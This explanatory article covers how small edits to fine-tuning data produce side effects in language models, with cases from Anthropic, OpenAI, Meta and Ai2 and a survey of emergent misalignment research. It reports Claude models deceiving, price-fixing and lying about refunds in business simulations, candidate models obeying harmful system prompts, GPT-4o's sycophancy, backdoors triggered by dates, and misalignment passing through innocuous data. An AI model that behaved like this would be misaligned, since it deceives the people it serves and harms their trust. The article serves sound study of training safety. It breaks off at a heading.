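# How small changes to fine-tuning data shift a language model's behaviour

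## Fine-tuning data, its versions and what counts as a side effect

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. The developer uses a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples to adjust the pretrained model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that its answers come closer to what the examples call for. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) distinguishes pretraining, which gives a model its command of language and its general knowledge, from the later stages, called post-training, which adapt it to follow instructions, specialise in tasks and behave helpfully.

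Developers often revise these collections. They add a few hundred examples to fix a fault, or remove a set that caused one, and train again. Sometimes the new model also answers differently on subjects the edit didn't cover.

Most published experiments on such effects train a finished model on one narrow dataset alone. Developers more often add a small dataset to a mixture of hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and the rest of the mixture may dilute or counteract the small dataset's effect. A result from training on a narrow dataset alone is therefore weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a large mixture.

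### Demonstrations, preference pairs and tasks with a reward

A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer that the model should give. Training on demonstrations, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

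$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to use such pairs, which is to train a separate reward model on them and then use its scores to guide the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

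A task with a reward has a prompt and a way of scoring answers, but no answer to imitate, so the model writes its own. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that *WildTrace* (2026) describes as widely used, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares them with one another. If it writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and three are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375. In the simplest form of the method, training then makes the right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.375. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the task contributes nothing, so adding the same task can change one model but not another.

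Developers often use all three kinds in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released both the training data and the weights for its Olmo 3 family of models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for each kind. Ai2 trained the Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, on about 2.15 million prompts with demonstrations, 260,000 with preference pairs and 172,000 with rewards. Programs check the answers to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following tasks. They can't check open-ended chat, so the team used an LLM judge for it, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric.

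The effect of a piece of text in training depends on the kind of data it is part of. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, and trained it further on answers by a larger model, Qwen3 32B. The average fell to 64.5. They also paired Qwen3 32B's answers with much worse ones from a very small model and trained their model to prefer the former, and the average rose to 72.9. They conjecture that imitating Qwen3 32B's answers did harm because they were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already been trained on, but that the contrast with worse answers was still informative.

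Training can also differ in which weights it changes. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Many experiments on side effects use LoRA because it takes less memory and compute.

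### Dataset versions and their components

A dataset version is the exact collection of fine-tuning examples, with their weights and order, that a developer uses for one training run. Correcting one answer or doubling the weight of one subset creates a new version.

Developers build almost every large version of a fine-tuning dataset by combining smaller datasets that separate groups made for different purposes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these smaller datasets chunks, each with its own intended behaviour, and note that developers may never audit the combination as a whole.

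The demonstrations for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, come from 16 datasets, the largest with 752,997 mathematics examples and the smallest with 290 prompts about the model's own identity. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a first version of the data, with 2,268,468 examples. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they filtered out irrelevant prompts, such as requests to generate a photo, and answers that gave the identity of some other model. This second version has 2,253,916 examples, 0.6% fewer. Comparing the two finished models can't isolate the effect of the filtering, because they also differ in size.

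### Retraining against continued training

Suppose a developer has trained a starting model on version 1 and now wants to add some examples. The developer can retrain, which means going back to the same starting model and training it on all of version 2, including the old examples. Or they can continue training, which means taking the model already trained on version 1 and training it on the additions. Continued training takes less compute, and some production systems rely on it. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (2025) describes one that fine-tunes the most recently deployed model on each batch of new data and then tests whether the result is an improvement.

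The two procedures can produce very different models from the same examples. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tried both on Qwen3-8B with four customer-support datasets: sorting requests by intent, answering questions from product articles, summarising dialogues and writing chatbot responses. When they trained on all four together with full fine-tuning, the model labelled 97.7% of the intents correctly. When they trained on the four one after another, starting with intents, the final model labelled 25.9% correctly. The model had labelled 89.7% correctly before any of this training, so the later stages lowered its accuracy by more than the intent data had raised it.

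In a joint run the intent examples keep appearing, so an update that makes the model worse at them raises the loss. In a sequential run they appear only in the first stage, so later updates can undo what the model learned without raising the loss, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the order, training on chatbot responses first and intent classification last, the model scored 98.9% on intents, but its chatbot responses dropped to 27.4 on a word-overlap measure where a specialist model scored 42.3. In the original order, sequential LoRA did less damage, and the model still scored 78.6% on intents. These runs used large, narrow datasets in succession with no old data mixed in, and a few hundred added examples may do much less harm.

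The obvious remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, tried this on models that match a developer's question to the relevant files in a changing codebase. The model forgot when the mix had too few old examples and failed to learn the changes when it had too many. With a suitable ratio, continued training gave the best overall balance between new and old code, though full retraining was still the most accurate on new code. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) notes that forgetting often occurs despite replay.

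Starting weights can matter even when no data is missing, so forgetting is not the whole explanation either. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) compared a network trained from random weights on a full dataset with one trained first on half of it and then on all of it. Both ended up training on the same data, and continuing did not lower training accuracy, but the continued network did worse on test samples. Neither network was a pretrained language model, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to what happens in fine-tuning. The Olmo team found that earlier training can also help. Their Instruct model averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks when they started its supervised stage from the reasoning model, and 44.5 when they did not.

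Retraining a model is not always better than continuing to train it. In the experiments of *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), models that first learned a broad rule and then a revision of it usually ended up more accurate than models that learned the final rule directly, though OLMo models trained with LoRA did better when they learned it directly. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) found that order made almost no difference, with scores within 0.2 points of one another, in a design where each stage trained its own adapter blocks and could not overwrite earlier learning. After continued training, a change in behaviour reflects both the added examples and the procedure, so researchers can isolate the effect of the examples only by retraining a model with the same settings.

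### The behaviour shift

To compare two models one needs a behaviour, a fixed set of prompts and a way of scoring answers. Call the prompts $P$, the models trained on the two versions $M_1$ and $M_2$, and the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ $J(x,y)$. The behaviour shift is the mean score of the new model minus the mean score of the old one, on the same prompts:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M_2(x)}\,[J(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M_1(x)}\,[J(x,y)].$$

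We use the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In practice, we estimate it by sampling several answers and averaging their scores. For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, $J$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the shift is a change in accuracy.

For a more loosely defined behaviour, $J$ usually comes from an LLM judge. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have a judge score each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it shows the behaviour. They train on about 150 examples with no other data, so they compare the trained model with the model before that training. They count a dataset as eliciting the behaviour only if the mean score after training is above the 95% confidence interval for the mean score before it.

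Different changes in behaviour can produce the same change in a mean score. If the old model averages 0.04 on a rubric for flattery and the new one 0.11, the shift of 0.07 could mean, on Ye and colleagues' scale, that 7 more answers in every 100 flatter the user outright, or that 35 more show a faint trace of flattery. The judge can also introduce error. Ettinger and colleagues report that LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so an edit that only lengthens answers might register as an improvement. Some of any shift may also be seed variation, the differences between models trained on identical data that come only from random initialisation and data order.

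### Target behaviour, wanted generalisation and side effects

The target behaviour is the one the edit was meant to change. A side effect is a change in behaviour outside the domain of the added or removed examples.

Ordinary generalisation is the point of fine-tuning. A developer who adds demonstrations of following exact formatting instructions wants the model to follow instructions that appear in none of them. In its tests of candidate components, the Olmo team trained a model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then on the same mixture plus up to 100,000 instruction-following examples. The score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 61.7 to 74.1, which is the intended generalisation. The score on a set of school mathematics problems also rose, from 30.1 to 42.2, and the score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.6. Both of these changes are side effects, the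 first welcome and the second unwelcome. The addition was large compared with a routine edit.

Training on a single dataset produces a similar pattern. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Coding data raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points. Mathematics data lowered its accuracy at judging the sentiment of product reviews by 17.45 points.

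A much smaller component of a real mixture had a side effect. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, included 220 prompts about the model's identity among some 940,000 examples, to teach the model who made it. Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models too. The developers wanted the model to generalise by correctly answering new phrasings of "who made you?", but falsely saying that Ai2 made Claude is a side effect.

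What counts as a side effect depends on how broadly one defines the domain. Someone who describes those 220 prompts as examples about language models in general could see the error about Claude as a failure within the domain. It helps to write the domain down before looking at the results. A side effect need not be surprising or harmful, although Ye and colleagues collect only surprising ones. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves in broadly harmful or deceptive ways.

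### How small is a small change?

If a version of the dataset has 100,000 examples of 200 tokens each, adding 300 examples of 1,000 tokens each increases the number of examples by 0.3%. But the old examples total 20 million tokens and the new ones 300,000, so the additions make up about 1.5% of the tokens in the new version, about five times their share of the examples.

Which figure is the better guide depends on how the training code averages the loss. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, longer examples count for more, and the additions have roughly 1.5% of the weight in the updates. If it averages within each example first, every example counts equally and the additions' share is near 0.3%. Ettinger and colleagues averaged over tokens in their reinforcement learning stage. Where the code computes the loss only on answers, as is common in supervised fine-tuning, only the answer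 tokens should be counted, so a long prompt with a one-word reply adds very little.

Repetition raises the share further. If the developer includes each of the 300 examples four times, the examples supply 1.2 million of 21.2 million tokens, or 5.7%. Multiplying their loss by four has the same effect on their share of the total. Going through the entire dataset twice doesn't change the share, because old and new examples double together. Repetition on this scale is routine. The largest component of the Olmo 3 Think data includes each mathematics prompt 16 times, with a different answer each time, so its 752,997 examples cover roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

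An edit can also be a tiny share of the fine-tuning data but most of the data on its subject. Tülu 3's identity prompts were about 0.02% of the examples, yet they were the only ones in the mixture about the model's identity.

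## What developers found after adding, removing or omitting training data

Anyone can look up Tülu 3's identity prompts, because Ai2 publishes its training data. Most companies keep theirs private, so outsiders usually learn what caused a side effect in a commercial model only if the company explains it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each done so at least once.

These models all learned from large mixtures of data, so the accounts are closer to ordinary practice than experiments on a single narrow dataset. They are also much vaguer, since none of them gives the size of the data behind the problem or describes an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without one part of the data to see what that part contributed. We mostly depend on the company's word for what caused each change, though some companies offer more support than others.

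### Claude Opus 4.8 and the missing business training

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. In the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the tests run before release, Anthropic reports that it found this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and dropped it for the new model. Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, about six weeks after Opus 4.7.

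The passage is about training environments, which are usually simulated tasks with a reward, so the removed material was probably a set of tasks with no example answers to imitate. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks there were or how much of the training they made up.

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, shows most clearly what shifted. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices, and its score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in other recent Claude models. It still fixed prices with competitors, but less often than those models had.

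Opus 4.8 also made far less money than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Several other scores in the system card got worse between the two versions, and Anthropic connects only the business losses to the removed training.

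| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 | Removed training: more scams, weaker negotiation |
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 | The same |
| Prompt injection succeeds within 100 attempts, with thinking | 6.0% | 9.6% | None; the benchmark is noisy at such low rates |
| The same, without thinking | 4.8% | 14.4% | None; the same caution |
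| Refusal of harmful computer-use tasks | 89.3% | 81.7% | Starts tasks without examining the intent behind them |
| Accuracy on questions about social groups when the text states the answer | 81.3% | 72.1% | Too often answers that it can't be determined |

Anthropic doesn't describe how it traced the behaviour to the business training, saying only that it monitors how different training environments affect alignment. It had some outside warning, since Andon Labs had already reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a third Claude model, Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's explanation mentions the business training only in connection with Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.6 never had that training, something else must have caused its similar behaviour.

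The immediate fix was only to remove the training. Anthropic says it is now working on a way to teach business skills without the dishonesty.

#### How much did the removal cause?

The two models differ in much more than this. Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3% for Opus 4.7, and the removal of some business training is unlikely to explain that gain. Comparing the two releases can't separate the effect of the removal from the effects of everything else Anthropic changed in those six weeks. Anthropic may well have better private evidence from comparing models trained with and without these tasks, but it hasn't described any.

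Andon Labs has a different explanation for part of the lower balance. A Vending-Bench run is so long that the transcript outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The test software then compacts the transcript by replacing older text with something shorter, and the model loses details. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, and the software compacted its transcript more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 was forgetting more. This would explain why, in the table, Opus 4.8 earned less at maximum effort than at high effort while Opus 4.7 earned more.

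Reasoning length doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. At high effort, Opus 4.8 used about a fifth as many reasoning tokens as it did at maximum effort, which is roughly the number Opus 4.7 used at maximum effort. Comparing those two runs largely removes the effect of reasoning length, and Opus 4.8's balance was still 47% lower, at $5,787 against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. This is a rough estimate because the system card gives one balance per setting with no error bars, and Opus 4.7's balance differs by about $3,000 between its two settings.

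Anthropic's explanation covers the scams and the bad deals, but Andon Labs also saw failures that didn't involve dishonest counterparties. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, a version of the test in which several models compete, it priced a Coke well above its rivals and didn't lower the price when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026) that these failures also come from the missing training, and that omitting it did considerable harm. His inference is reasonable, since training in business skills presumably covered restocking, but frequent compaction could also make a model forget to restock. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of spatial reasoning, where business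 training should hardly matter.

Opus 4.8 ended with a lower balance than Opus 4.7 mostly because it was less competent. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Andon Labs rejects the explanation that Opus 4.7 had made its money by cheating. Earlier tests had shown that the simulation doesn't reward bad behaviour enough to make a difference, and GPT-5.5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8 without misconduct. The removed training apparently taught a useful skill and a bad habit together, and Anthropic had no quick way to keep the skill without the habit.

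#### The weaker resistance to prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email it has to summarise. The rates in the table come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Each rate is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, measured across 19 scenarios.

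Anthropic does not link the rise to the removal, though at least one commentator has. The link is plausible, because training against adversarial agents might well make a model more suspicious of hidden instructions. Anthropic cautions that small differences on the benchmark mean little, because its recent models have nearly saturated it. But this difference does look real, because the models ranked in the same order in a week-long contest run by Anthropic and Gray Swan, where expert attackers competed for prizes without knowing which models they were attacking. Opus 4.8 was again weaker than Opus 4.7 and stronger than Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model.

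Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. The model may have become more trusting in general, perhaps because it no longer practised against adversaries, or Anthropic may have deliberately trained it to raise fewer false alarms. Either would explain both changes, and only retraining the model would show which happened.

#### Was the dishonesty a side effect?

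If the removed training was about business, lying to a customer about a refund falls within its domain. The dishonesty would count as a side effect only if it also appeared in other domains, such as coding or medical advice.

Anthropic doesn't say how far the dishonesty spread. In its release post for Opus 4.8, it reports substantially lower rates of deception and other misaligned behaviour than for Opus 4.7 across its alignment assessment, and says the new model is about four times less likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. These improvements extend well beyond vending machines, as one would expect if the business training had done broad damage. But Anthropic doesn't mention the removed training in the post, and it trains all its models to be honest, so other changes could have produced the same improvements.

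There is also some doubt about whether the better behaviour on Vending-Bench reflects ethical motives. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning was usually about the bad consequences it might face. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain.

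#### What later models did on the benchmark

The improvement on Vending-Bench didn't last. Twelve days after Andon Labs reported on Opus 4.8, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next Claude model as a step back towards the earlier ones. Opus 5 followed in July and set a Vending-Bench record with a mean final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic describes this as competitive operation, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the balances in the table.

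Opus 5 achieved its result partly by inventing competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. Across all runs, it broke 11 truces with rival models, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, which again suggests that a model can win the simulation without cheating.

If Anthropic had brought back some form of business training by then, the return of high profits and dishonesty together would fit its account of Opus 4.7 very well. If it hadn't, then other training can also produce both, and the removed tasks were only one of several possible causes.

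In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit, in which other models tested it in many simulated situations. Its resistance to prompt injection also improved. So a model can do better than Opus 4.8 on average across many situations but worse in a particular one.

### The dataset that Anthropic left out by accident

A year before it removed the business training, Anthropic accidentally left a fine-tuning dataset out of the training of early candidates for Claude Opus 4, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). These candidates were versions that the company trained and tested before choosing one to release. The missing dataset was meant to teach them to resist harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model what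 role to play.

These candidates readily followed such instructions. They would help plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt set them up to do so. When a prompt cast the model as an agent shopping on the dark web, it tried to buy stolen identity data and weapons-grade nuclear material.

Anthropic found the problem by testing the candidates' behaviour, and only then realised that the dataset was missing. It restored the dataset and made other corrections over several rounds. By release, it considered the problem largely solved.

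This is better causal evidence than most of what companies publish, because the omission worked as an accidental ablation. Models trained without the dataset misbehaved in the way it was meant to prevent, and those trained with it mostly didn't. But Anthropic made its other corrections in the same period, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the dataset.

The behaviour that changed was the one the missing dataset was meant to teach, so strictly speaking this isn't a side effect. The rest of the mixture presumably contained plenty of examples in which the model refuses a harmful request from a user, but those refusals evidently didn't carry over well enough to the same request in a system prompt. Like Tülu 3's identity prompts, the missing dataset taught a behaviour that the rest of the mixture didn't adequately teach.

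### Llama 2 and the answers that Meta kept

Meta reported a much milder loss in 2023. *Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, describes training the model's chat version over several rounds. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer, a method they call rejection sampling. Up to the third round, they used only answers from the immediately preceding version, so the third version was trained on answers from the second but not the first.

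The models kept improving overall, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The researchers noticed this by reading its output rather than from a benchmark score. In later rounds they also added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures.

They treat the loss as forgetting, which is plausible. When a model is next trained on its own best answers, it gets little practice at any skill that few of those answers show. If the second version rhymed slightly less well than the first, the third had only those weaker rhymes to learn from, because the team had set the first version's answers aside. Adding those answers back amounts to replay, which developers also use to prevent forgetting in continued training.

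The evidence for this is thin. The researchers judged the rhymes by eye, and between rounds they changed not only the selection of answers but also the human preference data and the reward model. The third version might have rhymed badly because the reward model at the time scored rhyming answers low. Still, the fix is some evidence, because it targeted the suspected cause and, by the researchers' account, worked.

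This case also shows that training data can change without an obvious edit. The team's rule about which answers to keep changed the contents of the data with every round, though nobody added or deleted a dataset on poetry.

### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

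The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI says that, besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI relied on these results and released it, though none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model specifically measured sycophancy. Within two days of the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

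In its second post, OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A small invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering answer 0.5, and that training uses a weighted average of all signals:

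$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose a new signal scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. With a weight of $w = 0.2$, the candid answer gets $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.64$ and the flattering one gets 0.56, so training still favours candour. A second new signal with the same scores and weight would also leave the candid answer ahead if the developer added it alone. If the developer adds both, their total weight is 0.4, the candid answer gets 0.58 and the flattering one gets 0.62, so training now pushes the model towards flattery. This happens once the total weight of the new signals exceeds one third, which neither signal reaches by itself.

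Some of OpenAI's real changes were not reward signals, so this can only be part of the explanation. The company also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

The rollback is fairly strong evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, since the older version had been running in the same product for the same users without this degree of sycophancy. It isn't evidence about which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with each change left out, and also with pairs of changes left out, because it suspected that the changes acted in combination. Even four changes have 16 possible combinations. OpenAI did not report any such experiment in its posts, so its explanation about the weakened primary signal is best taken as an informed guess.

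### The goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit came from a reward signal, not from an added dataset about goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for an enthusiastic and playful mentor. To train the model for this personality, OpenAI rewarded answers in that style, and the reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

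After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, though no benchmark score had fallen and no training metric looked wrong. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include "goblin" and "gremlin". The words didn't seem alarmingly frequent at the time. Only after the habit became hard to ignore in GPT-5.4 did OpenAI connect it to the Nerdy personality.

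OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For future training, it removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins.

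#### Evidence that the reward was the source

OpenAI took answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest count that gives this percentage is 16 out of 21. If the datasets were independent, a reward that favoured neither kind of answer would score the creature answers higher in at least 16 of 21 about once in 75 tries. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance.

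Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks call for both goblins and high scores. However, the reward may still not have favoured the word "goblin" itself, because it was supposed to favour playful answers, and these probably mention more creatures than dull ones. This distinction matters little for the spread of the habit, since training makes every part of a highly rewarded answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

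The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt in place. OpenAI tracked how often the words came up during training in both conditions and found that the rate without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. For example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100, mentions without it might have risen from 1 in 8,000 to 4 in 8,000. Both rates would quadruple, so the habit could spread everywhere and still be heavily concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

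The second rise is a side effect by the definition used here, because it occurred outside the setting that OpenAI trained. It is good evidence of transfer within a single training run. Something else in the same run might have raised both rates, but no other cause is as consistent with the audit of the reward.

#### From reward to training data

The habit could then pass from one model to the next because OpenAI reuses its models' answers as training data. The reward used in reinforcement learning made answers with creatures more common, and some answers from that stage went into later supervised fine-tuning demonstrations. A model trained on those demonstrations is more likely to write about goblins from the start, and its answers can enter the next set of demonstrations. Reusing answers in this way also makes dataset versions harder to manage in general.

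OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The flaw in the reward had spread to the data, so removing the reward wasn't enough. A new model could pick up the habit from the demonstrations even if no reward favoured it. GPT-5.5 seems to support this, since it used the words more than its predecessor despite never having the personality that started the habit. But OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the old reward may also have been active in that run. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from the demonstrations. To measure that, it would have to train GPT-5.5 again on the filtered data with the same rewards, which would take a great deal of computing.

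## Experiments on narrow datasets and their effects in other domains

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples takes far less computing than retraining a commercial model like GPT-5.5, so researchers can repeat it several times, changing one thing about the data each time to see which change matters. Most of the controlled evidence on side effects comes from experiments like this. In nearly all of them, the model trains only on the narrow dataset, though an OpenAI study of beneficial traits is the main exception.

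### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in a paper they released in early 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. When they asked the model about things other than programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). On eight open-ended questions that Betley's team had selected, about one answer in five was misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

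The team also trained models on two control datasets of the same size. In one, the assistant writes secure code. In the other, it writes the same insecure code, but the user has requested it for teaching purposes. Neither control produced the broad misalignment.

The secure-code control suggests that coding data in general isn't the cause. The teaching control is more informative, because the model learns to write identical code and only the request differs. The harm seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant, which sabotages a trusting user in one dataset and does what the user asks in the other. Inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the training data to limit side effects, relies on the same contrast.

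The secure-code dataset is an imperfect control because it differs from the insecure-code dataset in more than the security of the code. Domingues and colleagues point out that fewer than 5% of its prompts also appear in the insecure set. When they trained eight open-weight models on the secure code, seven showed little change in alignment, but Ministral-3-14B became clearly more misaligned. For that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any code, secure or not.

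Datasets without code can also cause emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues collected 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause it, including datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers, law and medicine. Researchers have also produced it with reinforcement learning, by letting a model learn to exploit flaws in its reward.

### Bird names, numbers and other harmless-looking data

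A reviewer who read the insecure code carefully would find something wrong with it. Later experiments used examples that would pass such a review.

In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The examples contain no mention of the date and no request for a persona. But these names are much more likely to appear in 19th-century texts, and the model seems to have learned the period along with the names.

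The same work includes a set of 90 harmless answers about tastes and biography that all fit Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them took on his persona. Some of its other datasets also have a trigger. One set of 400 examples about food produced a bias towards Israel that appears when the prompt includes a date in 2027, the year in the training data, or 2028, which the model never saw in training. A tester who left out the date would miss the bias. Domingues and colleagues include these datasets in their collection but treat the phenomenon as related to, but possibly distinct from, emergent misalignment. Such effects don't seem rare, since Ye and colleagues have produced 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects.

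*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which training data changed a model's behaviour even though a person could find no connection between the two. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned "teacher" and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Reading the examples in a dataset therefore can't guarantee that the dataset is safe to train on.

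### Economics answers that shifted political views

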